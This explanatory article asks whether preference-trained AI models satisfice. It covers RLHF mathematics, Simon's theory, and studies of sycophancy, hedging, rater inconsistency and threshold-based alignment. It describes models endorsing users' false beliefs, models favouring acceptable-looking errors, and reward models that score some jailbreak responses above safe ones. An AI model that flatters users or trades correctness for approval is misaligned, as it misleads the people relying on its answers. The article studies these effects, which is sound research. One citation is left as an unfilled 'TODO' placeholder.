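# Do preference-trained AI models aim for acceptable answers rather than correct ones?

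## What satisficing means and how models are trained on human preferences

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, with further training to make it useful for answering questions. In part of that training, raters, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind raters pick. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

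A rater's choice is evidence about which answer is better, but raters can miss errors, favor a confident tone or lose patience. A model that learns from their choices might therefore learn to give answers people accept, whether or not those answers are correct or conclusive. Such a model could be said to "satisfice", or settle for good enough. The word comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who used it in a more precise sense.

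### Simon's theory

*Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Economists of the time treated administrators as maximisers who survey the options and take the best. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his doubts about this view to a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–5. Two officials agreed on the aims of the recreation programme but kept arguing over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against that of the other, but nobody could measure those returns. Each official instead pursued a nearer goal that he could observe, a green space for one and a supervised place to play for the other.

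Simon's 1947 book mostly described what limited rationality lacked. He proposed a mechanism for it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In the classical theory, a person choosing has to assign a value to every possible outcome and rank them all, but Simon saw no evidence that people do this when facing complicated choices. He proposed a much cruder scale, on which an outcome is either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0).

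Simon's everyday example is the sale of a house. Suppose the owner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price, and offers arrive one at a time. The owner turns down $13,000, then gets an offer of $16,000 and sells, without waiting to see whether someone would pay $25,000 the week after. The owner compares each offer with a threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, and stops at the first one that meets it. The threshold rises after a run of good offers and falls after a bad month. The 1955 paper did not name this process; Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in a follow-up a year later, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in their survey *Satisficing*.

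Someone who stops at a threshold may be maximising rather than satisficing. In an appendix, Simon considered a seller who knows how likely each size of offer is on each day. This seller maximises expected proceeds by taking the first offer above a calculated price, which on any given day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on. Artinger and colleagues also point out that maximising the chance of reaching a threshold is the same calculation as maximising a payoff of one above the threshold and zero below it. They argue that the final choice is not enough to show whether people use an aspiration level, so researchers have to study what a person inspected and when the person stopped.

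Simon later used the word more broadly. In his Nobel lecture, he said that decision makers can satisfice by finding "optimum solutions for a simplified world" or "satisfactory solutions for a more realistic world", and that neither approach is better in general. As an example of a simplified world, he described a factory planning its production under uncertain demand. The real problem is nearly unmanageable, but if the planner assumes that all costs follow a quadratic curve, the best rule is easy to compute. That rule is optimal for the assumed factory and at best satisfactory for the real one.

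### How preference training works

Training starts from a language model that has learned from a very large body of text. Developers usually first train it on example answers, so that it responds to a question with an answer rather than, say, more questions. The model at that point, before preference training, is the base model.

Next, the base model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks one. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, that raters compare answers because judging is far easier than writing, and people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some raters also record how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Almost everyone then reduces the result to a chosen answer and a rejected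 one.

Raters cannot score the enormous number of answers that training will generate, so developers build a stand-in. They train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B on question x depends only on the difference between the two scores:

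$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that raters pick A. With a lead of one point, they pick A about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, about 95%. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a question wouldn't change them, and no particular score marks an answer as acceptable. The comparisons don't show whether an answer is acceptable either, since raters pick a winner even when both answers are bad. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button comes closer to Simon's scale of satisfactory and unsatisfactory, but Lambert describes paired comparison as the convention.

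In the last step the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, y is an answer it gives to question x, and the first term is the average score of its answers. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, so a high score may mean very little for an answer unlike any the raters saw.

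Three common variants change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. AI feedback replaces the human rater with another model. With verifiable rewards, the score comes from checking the answer, for example against a known result or by running a program's tests. Developers of current assistants use a mixture of these. According to Lambert, they roughly use checks where there is a notion of a correct answer and preferences elsewhere. Many questions fit neither case well. A question about a drug interaction or a point of contract law may have a right answer that no program can check, so training has to rely on the grader's opinion.

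### The literal claim

Preference training does not reward satisficing in the literal sense, where a model is rewarded for reaching some level of acceptability and gains nothing by going further. The objective above is a maximisation and has no threshold. If one answer scores seven and another scores nine, training pushes the model towards the nine, even if every rater would have been content with the seven. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) says that in reinforcement learning generally, the reward function defines the objective and the learning system tries to maximise it. The KL penalty does hold the model back by penalising movement away from the base model, but it does not set a level at which to stop.

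Some training methods use thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes machine-learning systems that maximise one measure, such as accuracy, and only require others, such as running time, to reach a set level. Standard preference training instead combines everything into one score. The method closest to Simon's two-valued payoff needs no human preferences. It gives a program a one if it passes its tests and a zero if it fails, though training still maximises the chance of passing.

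Simon's broader usage fits preference training rather well. Developers cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they look for the optimum in a simplified world where goodness is a single number. Lambert lists many influences on that number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used, so correctness is only one factor among many. But this describes the developers' method and leaves open whether the finished model gives worse answers than it could.

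### Three versions that could be true

A maximising objective does not determine how raters behave or how the trained model answers questions. The example of the house seller with the calculated price shows that maximising can produce a rule for stopping early. Three weaker claims could therefore still be true, and each needs different evidence.

One possibility is that the raters satisfice. Someone with forty comparisons to finish may read only until an answer looks acceptable, much as the seller stops listening to offers. (Survey researchers have applied the same idea to people filling in questionnaires.) If raters do this, they should catch more errors when they have more time or earn more for accuracy, and they should miss hard-to-find errors more often than equally serious obvious ones. If extra time and money make no difference, the raters probably weren't stopping early, and may not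 know enough to recognize the errors. A rater who cannot follow a proof may judge its layout instead. As in the Milwaukee problem, the rater then works hard, but on a goal that is easier to observe.

Another version attributes the problem to the gap between approval and correctness. Among poor answers the two mostly go together, because nonsense is both wrong and unpopular. Once every answer is fluent and plausible, differences in approval may depend on tone, length or flattery, so maximising approval may no longer make answers more correct. The model is still maximising, so this isn't satisficing in Simon's 1955 sense, but it looks similar from outside because training improves correctness only up to the level that graders can detect.

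Testing whether preference-trained models aim for acceptable answers rather than correct ones requires measuring both rater approval and correctness on the same answers, with correctness judged by an independent standard such as an answer key. The evidence supports the idea if approval keeps rising during training while correctness levels off or falls, and counts against it if both keep rising. Level correctness is weak evidence on its own, since the model may have reached the limit of its ability while its explanations got clearer, and raters are right to prefer clearer explanations. A rising false positive rate, meaning that raters judge a growing share of the wrong answers to be right, is much stronger evidence. Even that would not show that raters were putting in too little effort, because a gap between approval and correctness can also come from mistakes in the reward model or from errors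 that no rater could have spotted.

In the remaining version, the model stops working on a task once it has an acceptable answer, although it could have found a better one. This is the closest to Simon's original idea, and it makes most sense where there is a search that the model can end early. It therefore fits a model that reasons at length before answering, or that writes code, runs it and revises it, better than one that writes its answer in a single pass, which involves no obvious search.

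Evidence of satisficing would be a model that stops at a passable result with time and budget left, then does better when the user asks for more or warns of a stricter check. If preference training is the cause, the trained model should also stop earlier than its base model on the same tasks. If further effort brings no improvement, the model had already done its best and the claim fails for that case. Early stopping can also result from penalties that developers sometimes place on long answers or heavy use of computing time. A model that stops early under such a penalty may be maximising with the penalty for further search included, like the seller who calculated the price.

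### What researchers can measure

Three narrower behaviours are easier to observe than satisficing itself. The first is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view against the facts or sound judgement. For example, a model might go along with a user who mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If training on approval makes sycophancy more common, that supports the gap version fairly directly, because the model is giving up correctness to agree with the user.

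Hedging means qualifying or withholding a commitment by expressing uncertainty, adding caveats, or giving both sides without choosing one. It is harder to interpret because a hedge is the correct answer to an uncertain question. Hedging can be judged by calibration, the match between the confidence a model states or implies and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty of them will be right. A model can be overconfident or underconfident, and a preference for acceptable answers could explain both, because raters might reward caution for being hard to fault or confidence for sounding expert. Poor calibration therefore can't support any of the three versions without evidence of what the graders were rewarding.

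Homogenisation is a loss of variety, either among one model's answers or across different models. It is only informative for requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a poem, because an arithmetic question should get the same answer every time. Even then, other things being equal, similar answers point towards maximisation rather than satisficing, because a satisficer can choose any answer that meets a threshold, while a maximiser can choose only among the top-scoring ones.

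## What the training objective rewards in theory

The preference-training objective has an exact solution. For any set of scores, it gives how often a perfectly trained model would produce each answer. Real training only approximates this solution, but calculating it helps separate the effect of the objective from the raters' influence on the scores.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that raters prefer answer A to answer B are $e^{\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)}$, so each point by which A's reward exceeds B's multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

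A model that maximises these scores, with the KL penalty holding it near its base, ends up with the following probability for each answer y:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the base model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. The notation follows *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), so from here on β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight that it stood for in the previous section. It now measures optimisation pressure, and a larger β means a harder push towards high scores. At β = 0 the model is still the base model. In this idealised form, training only changes the probabilities of answers that the base model could already give.

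### A pass-or-fail reward

A grader who used Simon's two-valued scale would give every acceptable answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Suppose 30% of the base model's answers to a question are correct and acceptable, 30% are wrong but look acceptable, and 40% are unacceptable, and let β be 3. Since e³ is about 20, training multiplies the weight of each acceptable answer by about 20 and leaves the weight of the others unchanged. The three groups then have weights of 6.0, 6.0 and 0.4, or 48%, 48% and 3% of the total.

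Training at β = 3 raises approval from 60% to about 97% and correctness from 30% to about 48%, but half of the accepted answers are still wrong. Increasing the pressure to β = 10 makes practically every answer acceptable, and correctness reaches its ceiling of 50%. If more careful raters catch half of the acceptable-looking errors, training at β = 3 raises correctness to about 63%, and the ceiling rises to two thirds.

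A model can therefore please nearly every rater, get better at the task and still be wrong half the time, even though nothing in the objective favours errors. The false positive rate also needs careful interpretation in this example. If all the unacceptable answers are wrong, raters in the first case accept 43% of the base model's wrong answers and 94% of the trained model's. The rate rises because the obvious errors have disappeared, not because the raters have become worse or the model has found a new way to mislead them. A better sign that training favours errors would be a fall in the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those that raters accept, but here that ratio stays at one to one.

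When the reward is flat above a threshold, every answer that clears the threshold earns the same amount, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the better ones. Dymetman (2026) works out the general case in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. As the pressure to earn reward grows, the solution approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with its unacceptable answers removed and the rest in their original proportions. The KL penalty keeps those proportions fixed, because shifting probability from one acceptable answer to another earns no reward and moves the model further from its base, which can only lower the objective.

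Under this formula, the approval rate after training also depends on the base model's share of acceptable answers. To reach 90% approval, a base model with 50% acceptable answers needs β = 2.2, while one with 10% needs β = 4.4. Two models trained with the same penalty can therefore end up with very different approval rates solely because they started with different shares of acceptable answers.

For a request with many good answers, such as a poem, a flat reward would preserve the variety of the base model. This holds only if, among other conditions, the base model had variety to begin with. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if a base model gives one acceptable answer a hundred times as often as another, it will keep doing so after training, however weak the penalty. They propose raising the reward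 of good but rare answers to compensate.

The KL penalty must also be present. Without it, a model that repeats one acceptable answer scores the same as one that gives many different ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that ordinary reward maximisation then tends to concentrate on a few of the equally good outcomes, even when neither poor exploration nor a badly chosen penalty is the cause.

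The model must also be able to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman shows what can happen when it can't, using a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. Each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the model has no direct way to match the last symbol to the first, and the easiest way to pass is to repeat one symbol. At a pressure of 5, the model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 10, it puts 97% on 000 alone. Loss of variety in a trained model is therefore weak evidence about whether its reward was flat.

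### Why forced choices are not flat

A rater comparing two answers that are both good enough still has to pick a winner, unless the form allows a tie. Ties are common where raters can choose them. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, 29.4% of comparisons in one released dataset were ties, according to *TODO* (2024). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on the same site, and 21.1% where the two models were nearly even. When the form has no tie option, raters have to decide those cases on some other basis.

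If raters choose at random between two answers they consider equally good, each answer wins half the time and the two get the same score. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes such random choices and finds that the reward model still misestimates how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. A consistent habit among raters has a larger effect. They may lean towards the longer answer, as *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found for clinical questions, or towards familiar wording, as *Verbalized Sampling* reports.

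If raters prefer the longer of two equally acceptable answers 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points. Training raises those odds to the power β. If the base model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the longer one 77% of the time at β = 3 and 98% of the time at β = 10. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", where the minority's preference has almost no effect on the model. It proposes a different penalty, under which the model would give the two answers in the same proportions as the raters' preferences, here 60 to 40.

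Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias, because it is a real feature of the raters' choices. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias toward familiar wording. The base model already gives familiar answers more often, and their higher scores then make them even more common.

Whether the habit affects correctness depends on which answers it favours, and a modest preference among raters can determine whether training lowers accuracy or more than doubles it. In the earlier example, suppose raters prefer the acceptable-looking errors to the correct answers 60% of the time, perhaps because the errors sound more certain, and the correct answers still score one point above the unacceptable ones. At β = 3, training then lowers correctness from 30% to about 23%. If raters instead prefer the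 correct answers 60% of the time, and the errors score one point above the unacceptable answers, correctness rises to about 76%.

In neither case does the model satisfice. Once all the answers are good enough, it goes on to maximise whatever decides the close calls.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

One thing that might decide close calls is whether an answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula for the trained model to this case. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and give each possible answer the value g = 1 if it endorses the belief and g = 0 if it corrects it. They then prove that training changes the average of g, which is the rate of endorsement, by exactly

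$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Training raises sycophancy on that prompt only if the covariance, taken over the base model's own answers, is positive, meaning that endorsing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones. The theorem also applies to other properties of answers. Setting g = 1 for a correct answer gives the condition under which preference training improves correctness, and setting g = 1 for a hedged answer gives the condition under which it increases hedging.

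How far the rate moves also depends on how consistently the base model gives one kind of answer. Suppose every endorsing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, and β = 1. A base model that endorses the false belief half the time will endorse it 73% of the time after training, but one that endorses it 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%. Training has little effect when the base model nearly always gives the same kind of answer to a prompt, because there are few answers of the other kind to reweight.

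Under weak pressure, the condition depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of the endorsing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. If the gap is positive, a little training makes the model more sycophantic.

Strong optimisation can reverse the result, because exponential weights depend heavily on the few highest scores. Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which every answer that endorses a false belief scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If, for example, 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3, the mean score is 1 for endorsements and 0.3 for corrections. When the base model endorses the belief half the time, weak optimisation (β = 0.5) raises the endorsement rate to 55%, but strong optimisation (β = 3) lowers it to about 2%. A few highly rated endorsements can just as easily cause the opposite reversal,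 so a reward model that favours corrections on average may still increase endorsement of false beliefs under strong optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters pick the endorsing answer in such pairs. This average can favor corrections even when endorsing answers win more often. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall but have a lower average reward, because log-odds give the one lopsided loss more weight than the nine narrow wins. When the choices don't fit the model, the link between raters and reward gap holds only if the raters' bias is larger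 than the error of the fit.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour endorsement for two reasons. A rater may simply find a supportive answer more pleasant, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will take the endorsing answer for the correct one. Sharing a misconception should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, feedback from users on their own conversations should produce more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, though Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

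They did test whether reward models favour answers that endorse the user's view in practice. They took factual questions from existing test sets and added a false belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty. In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, 64 from a model told to support the user's position and 64 from the same model told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

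On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, which counts against the idea that human comparisons generally teach models to agree. But a training signal that favours agreement with about a third of false beliefs still has a serious fault.

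The exact share may not be reliable. The instructions that produced agreement may also have produced a warmer or more assured tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may come from a preference for style. The reward models also had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and developers of commercial assistants often use much larger ones.

In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts behaviour under optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward score, so a larger N optimises more strongly for the reward. They split the prompts by the gap they had measured. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction.

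To some extent this had to happen, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. The result is still informative because the gap measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another's. In a separate comparison, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across all the prompts than the model it started from. The reward could still favour correction on most prompts, because the total effect also depends on the size of each gap and on how undecided the starting model was.

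Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty as a remedy. When a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every answer that endorses it, just enough to bring the endorsement rate back to that of the base model. In the simple case above, where every endorsing answer leads by one point, the penalty is one point. They prove that training with this penalty produces the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all trained models that are no more sycophantic than the base model.

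Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They point to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. Any such penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, but agreement is often conveyed through framing or omission. Their version also applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, so the developer has to identify those prompts. This is easy for questions with an answer key, but it may be as hard as judging correctness directly for the questions on which training most depends on human judgement.

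### Pooling raters who disagree

The analysis so far treats raters as a single population with one set of win rates. In practice, raters want different things, and a reward model is trained on their pooled choices without data on who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, including the rater's identity, mood and reading of the instructions.

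A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and raters who see all pairs of answers equally often.

The theorem lets us work out when a hedge would win. Suppose a question has a correct answer A, a wrong answer B and a hedge H that mentions both without choosing. Of the raters, 45% believe A and prefer a hedge to an error, so they rank the three A, H, B. Another 35% mistakenly believe B and rank them B, H, A. The remaining 20% are unsure, so they put H first and split evenly on whether A or B comes second. The win rates are as follows:

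| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | – | 55% | 45% | 0.50 |
| B (wrong) | 45% | – | 35% | 0.40 |
| H (hedge) | 55% | 65% | – | 0.60 |

Only a fifth of the raters choose the hedge first, but it beats both other answers in head-to-head comparisons. Raters who believe the wrong answer prefer the hedge to the correct one, and raters who believe the correct answer prefer the hedge to the wrong one. In the fitted scores, H leads A by about 0.27 points, and A leads B by the same amount. If the base model gives all three answers equally often, the trained model gives the hedge 61% of the time at β = 3 and 93% of the time at β = 10.

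Now suppose the last 20% of raters dislike evasion and rank H last, but still split evenly between A and B. The hedge's average falls to 0.40, B's rises to 0.50, and A has the highest average at 0.60. Training at β = 10 then produces the correct answer 93% of the time. In both versions, 55% of raters prefer the correct answer to B, and only the last 20%'s view of hedging has changed. So the theory alone doesn't settle whether preference training leads to evasive answers or committed ones. If more raters believed B, the same calculation would favour a confident error.

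The harm from careless rating depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned ranking still matches the average value that raters place on the answers. Raters who make random mistakes of this kind would make the data noisier, but more data would fix that. Raters who stop reading early miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones, so their mistakes favour answers with subtle errors, and more data would not remove that bias.

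Even when raters judge accurately, comparisons record which answer they prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. Most of the customers are well off and find it slightly annoying to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is very valuable to the minority, but the majority's preference wins more comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone.

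One experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues comes close to a contest between acceptable and excellent answers. Options lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, all raters value an option at its position on the scale. From 0.8 upwards, half of the raters value it at twice its position and the other half at zero, so its average value is still its position. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than one at 0.79. But the option at 0.79 has a Borda count of about 0.89, while the one at 0.9 has about 0.5 because half of the raters reject it. When the researchers trained an ordinary preference model on simulated comparisons between such options, its scores closely followed the Borda count. Here, pooled comparisons favour an answer that everyone finds decent over one that is better on average but divides opinion. In the Pell Grant case, by contrast, the majority's first choice wins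 and the minority loses out.

Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that raters disagree or that they were judging by different standards. The researchers tested it on a dataset in which raters had compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. That share fell to 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the hidden difference in standards.

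The range can also guide the choice of answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. For a second version of the new method, the figure was 32% when the researchers judged each answer by its average score and 13% when they used the bottom of its range. Its accuracy in predicting which answers raters found more helpful was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

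Judging an answer by the low end of its ratings makes sense for harmful requests, but it might encourage hedging elsewhere. In both versions of the example with A, B and H, the hedge is the answer that the fewest raters put last. A rule that guards against low ratings would tend to select it, even in the version where pooling the comparisons favors the correct answer.

### A method that satisfices by design

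Since standard preference training has no threshold, a developer who wants one has to build it in. Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), do this with a method called SITAlign, and cite Simon as their inspiration. They maximise one reward, such as helpfulness, and require others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a set level on average. With one secondary reward and a threshold c, the problem is

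$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r_1] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_2] \ge c$$

SITAlign guides the model's writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without retraining the model. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens, samples possible continuations from each, and scores them with every reward model. It then estimates how much weight the secondary reward needs to meet the threshold, and picks the next token using the combined score. The user can change the threshold from one request to the next.

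The solution has the same exponential form as before, with r₁ + λr₂ in place of the single score. For any one request, the method therefore behaves like a maximiser of some weighted sum of rewards. Unlike the weight in an ordinary weighted sum, λ adjusts to each case. It is zero if the answers already meet the threshold for the secondary reward, and otherwise rises only as far as needed to meet it. As with Simon's house seller, an observer could not tell from a single choice which procedure produced it.

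Chehade and colleagues justify the threshold with a small test. They generated answers to prompts from a safety dataset and scored them with a harmlessness reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless. Raising the score from −12 towards 0 would therefore improve harmlessness little by GPT-4's standard and might make answers less helpful.

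The SITAlign paper then compares its method with multi-objective decoding, which maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. The three tasks paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and the quality of a summary with its faithfulness to the source. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and each method was scored by how often it won or tied. The thresholds were set at the level that gave a 50% win-or-tie rate on the secondary goal.

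SITAlign did better on the primary goal in all three tasks. Its lead in helpfulness was 22.3% when the secondary goal was harmlessness and about 10% when it was humour. Multi-objective decoding did better on the secondary goals, as expected of a method that keeps optimizing them. When Chehade and colleagues raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, while the secondary score improved a little and then levelled off.

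The experiments support the claim that setting a threshold for a secondary goal can work better than continuing to maximise it. They provide less evidence about correctness. The threshold applies to an average, so individual answers can still fall below it, and the primary reward has no threshold at all. If that reward overrates acceptable-looking errors, SITAlign will favour them just as ordinary training does. GPT-4 also judged every outcome, including the faithfulness of the summaries, so the reported gains measure another grader's approval.

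## How people rate answers

How preference training affects correctness depends on what raters notice and reward. Survey researchers studied a similar problem long before anyone paid people to compare chatbot answers. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick used Simon's idea of satisficing to explain how people answer questionnaires when they don't want to think hard about every question.

### Satisficing in surveys

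To answer a survey question properly, a respondent has to work out what it means, search memory for information, form a judgement from it and choose the option that best matches. In Krosnick's theory, a "weak" satisficer does all four things with less care and tends to take the first option that seems acceptable. A "strong" satisficer skips the memory search and the judgement and gives an answer that looks reasonable. For example, they might agree with whatever the question asserts, give every item on a list the same rating or pick at random.

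The theory predicts more satisficing when a question is hard and when the respondent has little ability or motivation to answer it. An early test, *Satisficing: A Strategy for Dealing with the Demands of Survey Questions*, found that people with less cognitive sophistication satisficed more, but people who cared little about the topic did not.

Much of the theory also applies to comparing AI answers. The rater has to understand the question, read two answers, check their claims and weigh the results. The subject may be unfamiliar, a flat fee per comparison rewards speed, and the rater may never learn whether a choice was right. A weak satisficer would read both answers without checking either, and a strong satisficer would pick the longer one or guess. Some of Krosnick's signs of satisficing disappear, because a forced choice between two answers offers no statement to agree with and no "don't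 know" option. Order effects should remain, because a rater who settles for the first acceptable answer will favour whichever answer comes first. Showing the same pair in both orders would reveal this bias.

Research on raters has found that some contradict themselves, some miss errors, and some may see an error and prefer the answer anyway. Satisficing best explains the missed errors, because a person who stops checking early will miss the errors that take longest to find. Raters can contradict themselves because they have no opinion, and those who knowingly pick a flawed answer may have thought about it carefully.

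### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the ratings used in preference training don't reflect a preference at all. They examined two public datasets in which the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness. They used software that compares texts by meaning to pair closely matching items from the same rater, and counted a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%).

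The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of their own matching pairs. That is a higher rate than across all pairs combined, so a smaller number of fairly consistent raters must have contributed most of the pairs.

One PRISM rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same friendly offer of help three times, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. That reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have seen it differently each time. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, meaning a judgement formed on the spot. They call the greeting scores a non-attitude, a term from research on political surveys for answers with no opinion behind them, because it is hard to see what opinion anyone could hold about the greeting.

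The researchers sorted 44 exact repeats this way, and attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. Another four looked like confusion about the task, such as giving a 47 and a 1 to a chatbot that had only repeated the user's question, and the last seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. All 44 were picked because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also had to infer the rater's state of mind from the content. If they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, they recorded a non-attitude, though a rater who wasn't reading would have left the same scores.

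The PluriHarms total needs similar caution because its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged just three of those pairs to be equivalent. A careful rater should see a difference between the prompts in the other four pairs. In one of them, for example, one prompt asks for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. For the equivalent pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

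Inconsistent raters also tended to judge prompts less harmful. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. But the scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores. A rater who gives nearly every prompt 100 can hardly be inconsistent, and giving everything the same score is one of Krosnick's signs of satisficing, so a filter for consistency might keep some of the least careful raters. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

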